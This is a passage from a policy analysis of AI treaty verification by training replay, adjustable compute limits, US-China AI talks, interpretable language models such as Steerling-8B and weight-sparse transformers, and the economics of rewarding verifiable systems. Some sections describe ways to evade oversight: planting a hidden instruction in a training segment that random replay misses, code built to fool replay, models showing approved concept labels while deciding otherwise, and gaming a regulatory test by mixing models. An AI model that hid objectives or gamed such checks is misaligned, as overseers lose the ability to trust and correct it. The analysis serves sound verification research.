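If 1 per cent of segments are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one. This chance hardly depends on the length of the run. In a run of 100,000 segments, 300 checks repeat only 0.3 per cent of the work. Even if that run took 10²⁷ calculations, 1,000 of the chips in the earlier example could finish those checks in about 87 days. The 2026 design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also samples at random from records that the developer has already committed to, and uses network taps to collect the evidence.

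Shorter segments take less computation to replay but need more storage, because the developer has to save the model more often. Saving a trillion-weight model 100,000 times would take at least 200,000 terabytes. If the developer saved it only 1,000 times, 300 checks would repeat almost a third of the run, so the trusted data centre would have to be enormous.

One per cent of 10²⁷ operations is also a lot of computing. It equals 10²⁵, the point at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. Inspectors who wanted the same 95 per cent chance of catching a developer that had falsified 0.1 per cent would need about 3,000 checks. If the developer had altered one segment in 100,000, perhaps to plant a hidden instruction in the model, 300 checks would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a state that diverts computing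 on a large scale than one that makes a small, deliberate change.

The formula also assumes that replaying a false segment always exposes it. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to fool a replay is an open problem. If half of a developer's false segments could pass a replay, the chance of catching the developer with 300 checks would fall from 95 to 78 per cent.

Honest developers can fail a replay too. Computers round numbers, so chips that add the same figures in a different order can get slightly different totals, and the differences can grow as training continues. Suppose 1 per cent of honest segments fail for this reason. In 300 checks, an honest developer would expect three failures and one that had falsified 1 per cent of its segments would expect about six, too small a difference to support an accusation. Inspectors could ignore small discrepancies, but a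 dishonest developer could then hide small changes among them.

A developer can largely prevent false alarms by fixing the order of calculations and recording every random choice, though this usually slows training. A model that learns by using live software tools needs more records, because the tools may respond differently during replay. A treaty that relied on replay would therefore give developers a strong reason to make training reproducible and keep complete records.

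Inspecting models by replaying their training would give developers no reason to build readable ones. A replay shows that certain data and code produced certain weights, but not what those weights mean. An opaque model with complete records would pass, while a concept bottleneck model would fail if its developer had lost the saved weights. Inspectors would at least know what data the opaque model was trained on, which could help them look for the source of a hidden objective.

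### A computing limit that can rise

Aguirre's proposed treaty includes a reward that could depend on a system's design. Keep the Future Human describes how the treaty might come about. The American government would first ask companies, including foreign ones that use American-made chips, to stop any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ calculations. Within about a year, it would require companies to register runs above 10²⁵. Large clusters of chips would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working. The United States, China and other countries with advanced chip industries would then negotiate a treaty and set up an international agency. Members would restrict sales of advanced hardware to countries that stayed out.

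A second limit would cap the computing used to run a model at 10²⁰ calculations per second, or about 250,000 of the chips in the earlier example. The agency could lower either limit if better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing. It could raise a limit if it judged this safe, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees".

This is the clearest treaty-level reward for a verifiable architecture. It would also offset the performance gap directly, whereas a tax credit can only compensate the developer for selling a weaker product. If a provable system needed five times as much computing as an opaque one to perform as well, a special limit of 5 × 10²⁷ would cancel the disadvantage.

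However, the proposal does not specify that the higher limit would apply only to the system with the guarantee. If the agency raised the limit for everyone, the developer that paid for the proof would gain no advantage over rivals with opaque models, and the world would be less safe. The reward works only if the agency grants the higher limit system by system and withdraws it when a new version lacks a valid proof.

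Aguirre's method of counting could also penalise readable models. A model's total includes the computing that went into any larger model whose output it was trained on. This sensibly stops a company from evading the limit by training a small model on the output of a forbidden one. But one way to build a readable model is to train it to imitate an opaque one. If the opaque model took 8 × 10²⁶ calculations and the readable copy another 3 × 10²⁶, the copy would count as 1.1 × 10²⁷ and break the limit, although the opaque model was legal. The agency would need an exception for copies that are easier to inspect than the original.

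### Who would judge the guarantee

Aguirre leaves most approvals to national authorities. Before training a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, a developer would need its national authority to approve a safety and security plan. Above the computing limit, an international body whose members compete with one another would make the decision, which is the hardest technical judgement in the scheme.

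The International Atomic Energy Agency, the model for this body, is a poor precedent because its inspectors count material and do not have to decide whether an unfamiliar machine is safe. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear specialists Panda and McKeon (2026) explain that the agency's inspectors check whether civilian nuclear material is being diverted to weapons. Inspectors who count missiles under arms-control treaties do not have to judge a machine's safety either, and the parties to those treaties decide for themselves whether what they observe is consistent with the agreement.

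Each government could check the proof by running a small proof checker on its own computers, and honest disagreement about the result would be rare. Governments would argue about the specification and the world model. Aguirre's highest permitted tier requires, among other properties, a kill switch that nobody can remove and "alignment with human values". The United States and China could plausibly agree on what it means for a switch to work, though perhaps not on who may use it, but they are much less likely to agree on a formal definition of human values.

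Scher and Thiergart write that ideal international coordination might restrict dangerous AI on the basis of approved safety cases, but they mostly use limits on computing instead because the science of AI safety is too immature. Aguirre's adjustable limit would still require reviewers to make the difficult judgement about safety whenever a developer applied for more computing. They would have a fair chance of reaching a decision if the developer had to prove only something narrow, such as that a system for designing materials cannot send anything over a network. But that proof might not be enough to justify letting a model exceed the limit.

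Treaty members could reject even a valid proof for political reasons. If the leading country's developer applied first, every other member would have a reason to find fault with its proof. If approval had to be unanimous, one rival could block the application, but if a majority could decide, a country that expected to lose the vote might refuse to join. A developer that was 80 per cent sure its proof was valid, but thought a valid proof had only an even chance of approval, would put its chance of success at 40 per cent, and few companies would redesign their best model for those odds. Publishing the specification years in advance would help, because members would have to argue about the rule before they knew whose system would benefit.

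### Secrecy and worst cases

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered to accept three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and that inspectors sent to check might also spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

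Governments would face a similar choice between 300 and 3,000 replays. The formula gives the chance of detection, but governments have to decide how much cheating they can tolerate. A government that planned for the worst case would worry about a single altered segment and accept only a replay of the whole run. Panda and McKeon advise against planning this way, but accept that governments find it hard to avoid when a technology could have enormous consequences. Daley expects opponents of an AI treaty to exploit this by presenting every imaginable way to cheat as proof that the treaty cannot work. During the test-ban debate, opponents correctly pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity, but this would have been difficult to do without leaving other signs.

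Secrecy makes the problem worse. Missile silos are easy to recognise and have one purpose, whereas a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets. Daley places AI data centres in between. They are large and use a lot of power, but one cluster may serve commercial customers, scientists and the army. Records of its activity could show a rival how fast the country can mobilise computing and which sites do military work. If the country releases less data to prevent this, its rival becomes less certain and asks for more access. Better AI analysis does not necessarily help, because it also lets the rival learn more from the data it already has.

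Daley's answer is "filterability", which means that inspectors would receive the evidence of compliance separately from everything else, and the inspected country could check what they had collected. This requirement helps explain why treaty proposals concentrate on chips and records. An inspector who could read a model's internals might learn how it solves valuable problems, so inspecting a readable model could reveal more secrets than inspecting an opaque one. A proof about a gatekeeper might reveal very little, especially if the state could show that it had a valid proof without disclosing it. Rivals would therefore probably accept a treaty that rewarded provable gatekeepers more readily than one that rewarded readable models.

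Daley thinks a warning agreement is more realistic than a cap. Countries would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring, but could then train whatever they liked. They might accept this if they all feared surprise and none expected a small lead to last. A country that hoped for a permanent advantage would have little reason to warn the others. Any country that declared a run would have permission, so the agreement would not reward verifiable architectures.

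NIPP, an American defence think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapon, so a treaty that counts and caps it makes no sense, and that the real contest is over chips, energy and talent. This objection is strong against a treaty that limits AI as such, but weaker against a limit on large training runs, which depend on chips and power that inspectors can count. Daley accepts that training is only a temporary proxy for capability, since a reasoning model can gain new abilities by using more computing power when it answers.

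### The US–China dialogue

No government has agreed to anything like Aguirre's limit, but the United States and China have begun to talk about AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the talks to a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced an AI dialogue as one of the summit's results, but the United States did not at first issue a matching statement.

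Both governments confirmed the dialogue in September, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

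Definitions, which Panda and McKeon describe as both annoying and critical, are already a problem. The White House said the United States and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI. The difference may be harmless in a dialogue, but a treaty would need one agreed meaning for every term that determines who may train a model.

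Chinese officials appear to see this too. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the US-China AI talks for 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It expected the November session to begin by defining what counts as a major risk and what model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. The two countries would then decide which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens if one does not. Senator McNerney, who wrote California's SB 813, told Yuyuan Tantian that California could try out cooperation first if Washington moved slowly.

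In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and warn each other of serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the arrangement includes no commitment to slow development. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after an alert.

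A shared set of tests could eventually become a condition for releasing a model, but tests of behaviour would not favour verifiable models. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. When the article appeared on 24 November, the session planned for that month had not yet taken place.

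## How far interpretable language models trail opaque ones

A policy can reward interpretable language models only if developers can build ones that customers would accept. Interpretable models can often match opaque ones on loan records, but language is harder. Two recent designs try to make language models interpretable. Steerling-8B passes its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts, which seems to reduce performance fairly little but explains only the last step of the computation. Weight-sparse models have so few connections that researchers can follow some computations from start to finish, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as opaque models.

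### How Steerling-8B works

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, in February 2026. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), says people can trace any word the model produces to the prompt, to concepts they understand and to training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues published the full design and results in August in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They work for Guide Labs, which offers the model through a product called Clarity, so they have a commercial reason to present interpretability as having few drawbacks. However, anyone can download the weights and repeat the tests.

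An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, and its final layer turns those numbers into a score for every word that could come next. Steerling has a concept bottleneck between these two steps, like the medical model that scores a scan for named features before it makes a diagnosis. Language involves far more concepts than a scan, and no suitable list of them existed, so the team made one. An AI model tagged 44 million short passages with about 500 million phrases. Software grouped phrases such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", an AI model named each group, and merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the whole training set, about 11 billion passages.

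The bottleneck rewrites the list of numbers as a sum of three parts, and the final layer only adds up contributions. The score of any possible next word is therefore exactly

score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

The model learns the unlabelled concepts, about 100,000 in all, on its own during training. The remainder holds whatever neither set of concepts captures. At most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts can contribute to any one word.

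Suppose the model is writing about a loan and gives the word "default" a score of 10. The concept "credit risk" might contribute 4, "formal tone" 1, the unlabelled concepts 3 and the remainder 2. If an operator removes the "credit risk" contribution, the score falls to 6, and another word may then score higher. The operator can calculate this effect exactly because the score is the sum of the contributions.

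Tracing an output to the prompt means measuring how the output would change if a word were missing. Most language models aren't trained on text with gaps, so their response to a missing word is hard to interpret. Steerling is a diffusion language model trained to fill in masked words, so it has learned to treat a mask as a missing word. To trace an output to training data, the system searches an index for the passages most similar to it. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages caused the output. A novelist who suspected that the model had learned a sentence from her book would get a list of similar passages, which could help her investigate but wouldn't prove her suspicion.

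### Whether the labels drive the output

A model trained to match labels might learn to show the expected labels while making its decision some other way. An auditor would then see a sensible list of concepts and trust the model more, without good reason.

Madsen and colleagues answer with five conditions for an explanation to count as faithful:

- The concepts are part of the computation that produces the output.
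- The explanation correctly predicts what happens when somebody changes a concept or removes a word.
- The model has met such changes in training, so its reaction to them is meaningful.
- Each label accurately describes its concept.
- The concepts account for a stated share of the prediction, and the model reports the rest.

Steerling meets the first condition by design, and it meets the second exactly for changes made in the bottleneck itself. Information can bypass the concepts only through the remainder, and Guide Labs found that removing the remainder had only a small effect on several standard tests. In the instruction-following version, concepts supply 89 per cent of the total size of the contributions to a word's score. This is a good answer to the simplest form of the objection, because it shows that the concepts in the bottleneck affect the model's output.

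It is a weaker answer for anyone who wants to certify the model. The 89 per cent counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together, so it would be just as high if the model relied mostly on the unlabelled ones. A labelled concept can also encode information that its label doesn't mention. In an example from the paper, a concept called "sports" also encodes gender. If a lender used such a model, an auditor would see that "sports" had counted against an applicant and could miss the sex discrimination behind it.

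The bottleneck also leaves most of the model opaque. It can show that "credit risk" made the word "default" more likely, but the earlier layers that determined credit risk was relevant are an ordinary neural network. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim people can understand the whole model. Nearly all the labels are topics. About 80 describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups, and only eight concern alignment. A model's hidden objective could therefore appear under very few labels.

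Steering is a more demanding test, in which the researchers added a concept's own signal to earlier layers of the model. They tested 72 random concepts after the main training run, and an AI judge scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and separately for fluency. The average concept score rose from 0.03 to 1.07, so the signals clearly affect the output. But fluency fell from 1.11 to 0.97, and roughly a third of the concepts never switched on at any signal strength. The paper links this failure to rarer concepts.

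The team then trained the model specifically to respond to steering, which raised the concept score to 1.25 and fluency to 1.06. This makes steering more useful to customers, but the new scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness because the model was trained for what they measure. Describing the concept in the prompt had given the earlier version 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for fluency, which is slightly better on the paper's combined measure than steering the improved version.

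The evidence that the labels are accurate is encouraging but thin. Eight people rated how well different labels fitted the words most typical of 34 concepts. On average, they gave the AI-written labels 3.98 out of 5 and labels written by other people 3.50, while deliberately wrong labels scored much lower. But the words came from the training passages, so the ratings concern the list of concepts and are little evidence of what happens inside the model. To check the model itself, an AI judge compared each label with the words that the concept makes most likely, and gave an average of 3.81. A certifier would want people to repeat that check, especially for the concepts that matter in a particular use.

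### The gap to models of equal size

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with open models of 7 or 8 billion weights. A base model continues text, and further training turns it into an instruction model that answers requests. The two columns use different sets of tests, so scores cannot be compared across columns.

| Model | Base model, average of seven tests | Instruction model, average of six tests |
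|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The six other base models average 57.8, so Steerling trails them by about 6 points, or 11 per cent. That roughly matches the paper's main claim that Steerling comes within about 10 per cent of models trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. Instruction models matter more to most buyers, and among these Steerling trails by about 12 points, or 26 per cent. The most similar model is LLaDA, another diffusion model, whose instruction-training recipe Steerling largely follows. LLaDA scores 54.7, compared with 33.6 for Steerling.

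These figures are a poor measure of how much interpretability itself lowers performance. The other models had more training, and their own developers reported most of their scores, so the test conditions may differ. Steerling's developers also made mistakes unrelated to concepts. Late in training they masked too much of the text, and the model lost about a quarter of its best score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They also included too little mathematics and code. Further training repaired much of this and raised the score on a test of school mathematics problems from 14 to 44 per cent.

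A fairer comparison uses pairs of smaller models that differ only in whether they have the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues trained such pairs of both ordinary and diffusion models, with computing budgets that varied about a thousandfold. They report that the concept layer shifts the rate at which models improve with computing by a small, fixed amount, so the penalty does not grow with size. This is plausible because a fixed list of concepts takes up a smaller share of a larger model. The layer holds 89 per cent of the weights in a model with 10 million weights and 4 per cent in Steerling, and it would hold less than 1 per cent in a frontier model.

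The pairs don't measure one possible loss in performance. The team chose a diffusion model partly because masks make explanations more reliable. If diffusion models perform worse than ordinary ones, buyers would bear that loss too. The paper measures the two families' errors in different ways, so its results can't show whether they do. A developer could instead add the concept layer to an ordinary model, but would lose the reliable way to trace an output to the prompt.

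The most surprising claim is that interpretability improves with scale. In the smaller models, more compute made the concept layer better at detecting concepts, better at separating labelled from unlabelled ones, and responsible for more of each prediction. Training targeted all three directly, so these gains are not very surprising. The labels also became a better match for the words each concept promotes. No part of the training targeted this improvement, so it is the strongest evidence for the claim.

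It is less clear how far the improvement would go. Under one formula fitted to the smaller diffusion models, that match could not exceed 3.9 out of 5, while under another it could reach 5. Steerling's base model scored 3.77, a little below what both formulas predicted. Later training can also undo some of the gains. Teaching Steerling to follow instructions made its labelled and unlabelled concepts overlap considerably more, so a certifier would have to test the finished product rather than rely on earlier results.

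### Weight-sparse models

In an ordinary language model, each neuron has thousands of connections, which makes computations hard to follow. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models with almost no connections by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

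The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could perform the task with everything else frozen at its average value. In sparse models, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

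One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later component uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where that signal produces the matching mark. The circuit completely explains the model's behaviour on this task, whereas Steerling's concepts would leave the earlier steps hidden.

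The researchers also used a circuit to predict mistakes. One model chose between one and two closing brackets for a list by averaging its "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. The researchers therefore expected a very long list to dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. It did, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about an untested input is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible label.

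Gao and colleagues estimate that interpretable sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. An answer that costs one cent to generate with an ordinary model would cost $1 to $10 with a sparse one. Matching an opaque model trained with 10²⁶ calculations would take 10²⁸ to 10²⁹, which is 10 to 100 times the treaty limit that Aguirre proposes. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones, and they do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

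Size is a problem even for a developer with unlimited computing power. Gao and colleagues have not found a way to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Steerling has at least 80 times as many. A researcher needed about a day to interpret each simple circuit, and a capable model would have vast numbers of more complicated ones. Gao and colleagues accept that some complex abilities may have no simple description.

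Even small sparse models remain mostly unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights to see where the model's predictions changed. An AI model then wrote a short rule for when each weight mattered, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. About 15 per cent of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed their strictest test, as did 10 per cent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. Sparsity therefore helps a great deal, but most weights still have no reliable short description. Even a rule that passes explains only when a weight matters, not what it does.

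Sparse models might be more useful for inspecting ordinary models than for replacing them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal signals. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and sent the change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other type of quotation mark. Customers could keep using the ordinary model without losing performance. So far the method has worked only on tiny models and trivial tasks, and a second experiment had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest applying it to narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, which would take much less work than explaining a whole frontier model.

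### The gap to the frontier

A buyer in December 2026 can choose a frontier model, so the purchase depends on how far Steerling trails frontier models rather than models of its own size. Madsen and colleagues do not compare Steerling with any frontier model, and there is no score from which to calculate that gap, but it is clearly very large. Steerling's instruction model solves 49 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems and 10 per cent of a harder set, while frontier models prove new theorems and verify working software.

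Most of this difference probably comes from training compute rather than interpretability. Steerling's main training run used 320 chips for three weeks. With an extra round of training, the total came to about 7.6 × 10²² calculations, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. An opaque model trained with that much compute would also be far behind the frontier. A frontier developer would need to know how much its own next model would lose if it added a concept layer. The paired experiments suggest that the loss might be small, but they were run well below frontier scale.

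Forecasting from small models to large ones is also uncertain. Madsen and colleagues used their smaller models to predict Steerling's error in filling in masked words. One formula gave 2.61 and a simpler one gave 2.25, but the actual error was 2.72, higher than both. The first forecast was fairly close, but a frontier developer would have to extrapolate across another hundredfold increase in computing.

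Steerling's training also ended with examples of good answers, whereas frontier models gain much of their ability afterwards, when developers reward them for solving problems and completing long tasks. That stage could make the concept labels less accurate, because a model might score better by using a concept for something its label does not describe. Madsen and colleagues hope to counter this by rewarding models for using the right concepts. That might work, but it would also reward models for displaying approved concepts, which was the original objection. They conclude that a readable frontier model is feasible. Their results make that worth trying, but only a developer with a frontier budget could test the conclusion, by training two versions of the same model.

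The gap also depends on the task. A council sorting letters by subject might lose very little by using a small interpretable model, and would gain a record of the concepts behind each decision. For a software company that needs an agent to work alone for a day, such a model would provide almost none of the capability it was paying for. Average test scores are a poor guide to the gap in either case, so a government that wanted to reward interpretable models would need to measure it on the tasks it cares about.

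### Readable neurons in ordinary models

Some recent evidence suggests that developers may not need a new design. Researchers have long believed that neurons in ordinary models are hard to read because each one mixes several unrelated concepts, so they turned to sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that re-express a model's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers have found striking features this way, but Madsen and colleagues point out that training the same autoencoder twice can produce different sets of features, so it is unclear which ones the model uses. Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model itself.

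Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons can describe a model's activity with as few active units as sparse autoencoders use, and they traced circuits using those neurons. This suggests that existing models may be easier to interpret than researchers had thought, but a short list of active neurons explains a decision only if people can tell what each neuron does.

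The result is consistent with the finding that almost no single weight in an ordinary model has a reliable description. A person can know that a neuron responds to legal language without knowing what each of its thousands of connections contributes. Even knowing what every neuron responds to would not explain how millions of them together produce a decision.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. Better methods for reading neurons could narrow it for models that are already on sale. They would also raise an existing model's chance of passing, *q*, and lower the cost of getting it through, *K*, so a reward for readability would give developers less reason to build something like Steerling.

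If existing models qualified for the reward and the readings of them were accurate, the public would get readable models and customers would give up no performance. But this would hurt a company that had spent years on a new design, expecting that only new designs would qualify. If the test accepted a neat label for each neuron without checking what the neurons do together, existing models could earn the reward while the reasons for their decisions stayed hidden. A government could guard against both problems by announcing in advance how much of a model's computation an outsider must be able to explain, and by applying the same standard to every design.

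## How large a reward would have to be

A reward has to make up for the value of the work that buyers lose when they give up a better opaque model. Arbel's proposed tax credit would refund about 10 per cent of a certified system's price. That would cover very little of the loss, because a model usually costs far less than its work is worth.

### What a 10 per cent credit can do

Let *v* be the value of a completed task and *c* the cost of one attempt. Suppose an opaque model completes 85 per cent of tasks and a verifiable one completes 65 per cent at the same price. On average, each attempt with the opaque model earns the buyer 0.85*v* − *c*. With the credit, each attempt with the verifiable model earns 0.65*v* − 0.9*c*. The buyer switches only if

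0.1 × *c* ≥ 0.2 × *v*

which means that *c* must be at least 2*v*. Nobody would pay twice what a finished task is worth, and at that price even the opaque model would lose the buyer money.

More generally, a credit *s* closes a performance gap *g* only if

*s* × *c* ≥ *g* × *v*

If an attempt costs a tenth of what the task is worth, a 10 per cent credit closes a gap of one percentage point. Giving the verifiable model away would close a gap of 10 points. To close a gap of 20 points, the government would have to refund twice the price.

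Real prices are often even lower. In *Claw-Eval*'s (2026) tests, one attempt at a general office-style task cost an average of 63 cents with Claude Opus 4.6. The credit would be about 6 cents, which would outweigh a 20-point gap only for buyers who valued the task at 31 cents or less. *State of AI* (2026) makes the same point about programming, where code that saves a developer an hour is worth far more than the few dollars it costs to generate with a model.

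A percentage credit also shrinks as prices fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls rapidly, but a finished task may be worth as much to the buyer as before. If *c* falls to a tenth and *v* stays the same, the credit closes a tenth as much of the gap as before.

A smaller credit is enough if the buyer can spot a failure immediately and try again. If each new attempt has the same chance of success, the opaque model costs *c*/0.85 per finished task and the verifiable one costs (1 − *s*)*c*/0.65. A credit of about 24 per cent makes these costs equal, however much the task is worth. This might apply to code that comes with thorough tests. But a model that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, finds that agents can mostly either do a task more cheaply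 than people or not do it at all, so spending more on attempts soon stops helping.

A small credit could still decide whether a verifiable model is chosen for easy tasks. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), small and medium-sized models match frontier ones at straightforward classification, extracting information and answering short questions. Some of this work, such as sorting applications for a public service, matters enough to the people it affects that moving it to verifiable models would be worthwhile. The range of easy tasks is also growing. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), the best agent of 2024 completed 43 per cent of 690 workplace tasks, and the best of 2026 completed 97.7 per cent. Opaque models have almost no room left to improve on that test, so a verifiable model that kept improving would eventually catch up.

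### How buyers respond to discounts

Evidence from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models, also suggests that Arbel's 10 per cent credit would be a weak incentive. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet accounted for less than 30 per cent of use. Buyers may have had good reasons to prefer closed models that the benchmarks do not measure, but the price gap was still nine times the size of Arbel's credit.

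Demirer and colleagues also compared companies selling access to the same model, where buyers give up no capability by switching. Their preliminary estimate is that a 10 per cent price cut raises a seller's volume by slightly more than 10 per cent in the short run. A verifiable model that performs worse than its competitors would probably gain less from the same cut.

Much larger discounts do attract buyers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI discounted two new models, Terra and Luna, by 50 to 90 per cent for 19 days. Their share of all use on the marketplace rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Use of a third model, which launched on the same day but stayed at full price, rose only about 11 per cent.

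About 32 per cent of customers who used the discounted models kept using them in the six days after the offer. This is weak evidence that a temporary credit could have a lasting effect, because customers who stayed were still paying less than the original price. During the offer, OpenAI had also cut its ordinary prices by 80 per cent for Luna and 20 per cent for Terra, as it announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026).

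Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that rising AI bills were pushing companies towards cheaper Chinese models. Many buyers care about price, but they have seen cuts far larger than 10 per cent, and a competitor could cancel out the credit with an ordinary price cut.

### Excluding opaque models

A law that keeps opaque models off the market removes the buyer's better option and leaves a choice between the verifiable model and no AI. If a task is worth $100 and an attempt costs $10, the buyer still gains $55 on average from the verifiable model. The law works however much better the opaque models are, as long as the verifiable model is worth buying.

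The buyer bears the whole loss, though. It would have earned $75 with the opaque model, so the rule costs it $20 per task. A company with a million such tasks a year would lose $20 million, so it could profitably spend almost that much each year on lawyers and lobbyists to win a waiver. Public agencies have the same motive when they are the buyers, and they may be able to waive the rule themselves, as the US Air Force did with one of its Orange Book requirements.

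A subsidy that closed the same gap would cost taxpayers $20 for every $10 purchase. Buyers would have no reason to seek waivers, but the expense would push the government to end the scheme. A tax on opaque models would have to be just as large. With a 10 per cent tax, buyers would pay $1 to keep $20 worth of performance. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes the same objection to AI taxes in general, that firms may treat the tax as a fee and carry on as before.

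*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares mandates and subsidies in a mathematical model of one AI developer and several competing companies that use its product. The companies could be travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. A minimum safety standard raises investment in safety, but a strict one reduces profits and may drive the developer out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, at public expense. The model assumes that extra safety work never makes the product less useful, so it leaves out the performance gap. A rule that required a weaker product would reduce profits further.

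Tsoy's model is more useful for deciding who should receive a subsidy. When a developer improves its AI model, every company that uses it benefits, but the developer recovers only part of that benefit through its fees. Suppose an improvement costs $6 million and is worth $1 million to each of ten customers. If the developer can capture only half of that value, it loses $1 million, although the developer and its customers together would gain $4 million. Tsoy suggests that subsidising the developer could help correct this. A verifiable architecture is an improvement of this kind, because only the original developer can build it. Arbel's usage credit goes to buyers and would reach the developer only through higher sales or prices, so paying the developer to build the architecture might achieve more with the same money.

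### When a rule can keep out only the right companies

The reward a developer needs also depends on how well the test distinguishes verifiable systems from opaque ones. Suppose a developer would lose $300 million in sales by switching to a verifiable system and spend $100 million on building and verifying it. Preparing its opaque model for the test instead would cost $20 million. If the verifiable system has an 80 per cent chance of passing and the opaque one 50 per cent, the reward must be worth about $1.27 billion before switching pays. If the opaque model has no chance of passing, $500 million is enough, so a better test could cut the required reward by more than half.

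In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a test can keep out every company that breaks a rule without driving away any that obeys it. In their model, the regulator sees only a system's behaviour on a limited sample of cases. A company pays a fee to enter the market and chooses from a menu of licences, each of which lets it earn more or less depending on the test results. The regulator succeeds if every company that obeys the rule expects to earn more than the fee from some licence, and no company that breaks the rule does.

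They prove that this is possible exactly when the forbidden patterns of behaviour form a "credal set". In plain terms, any random mixture of forbidden patterns must also be forbidden. (The set must also be closed, which is a technical condition about borderline cases.)

Suppose a rule requires a system to answer more than 75 per cent of questions correctly in English and in Spanish. Model A scores 95 per cent in English and 65 per cent in Spanish, and model B scores the reverse, so both fail. If a company tosses a coin to decide which model answers each question, the combined system will score 80 per cent in both languages and pass, although neither model has improved.

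The regulator cannot fix this by changing the licences. Under any licence, the mixture's expected earnings are the average of A's and B's. If the mixture's expected earnings exceed the fee, so do those of at least one of the failing models. The regulator could exclude the mixture only by also excluding a genuine model that scores 80 per cent in both languages, because their test results would look the same.

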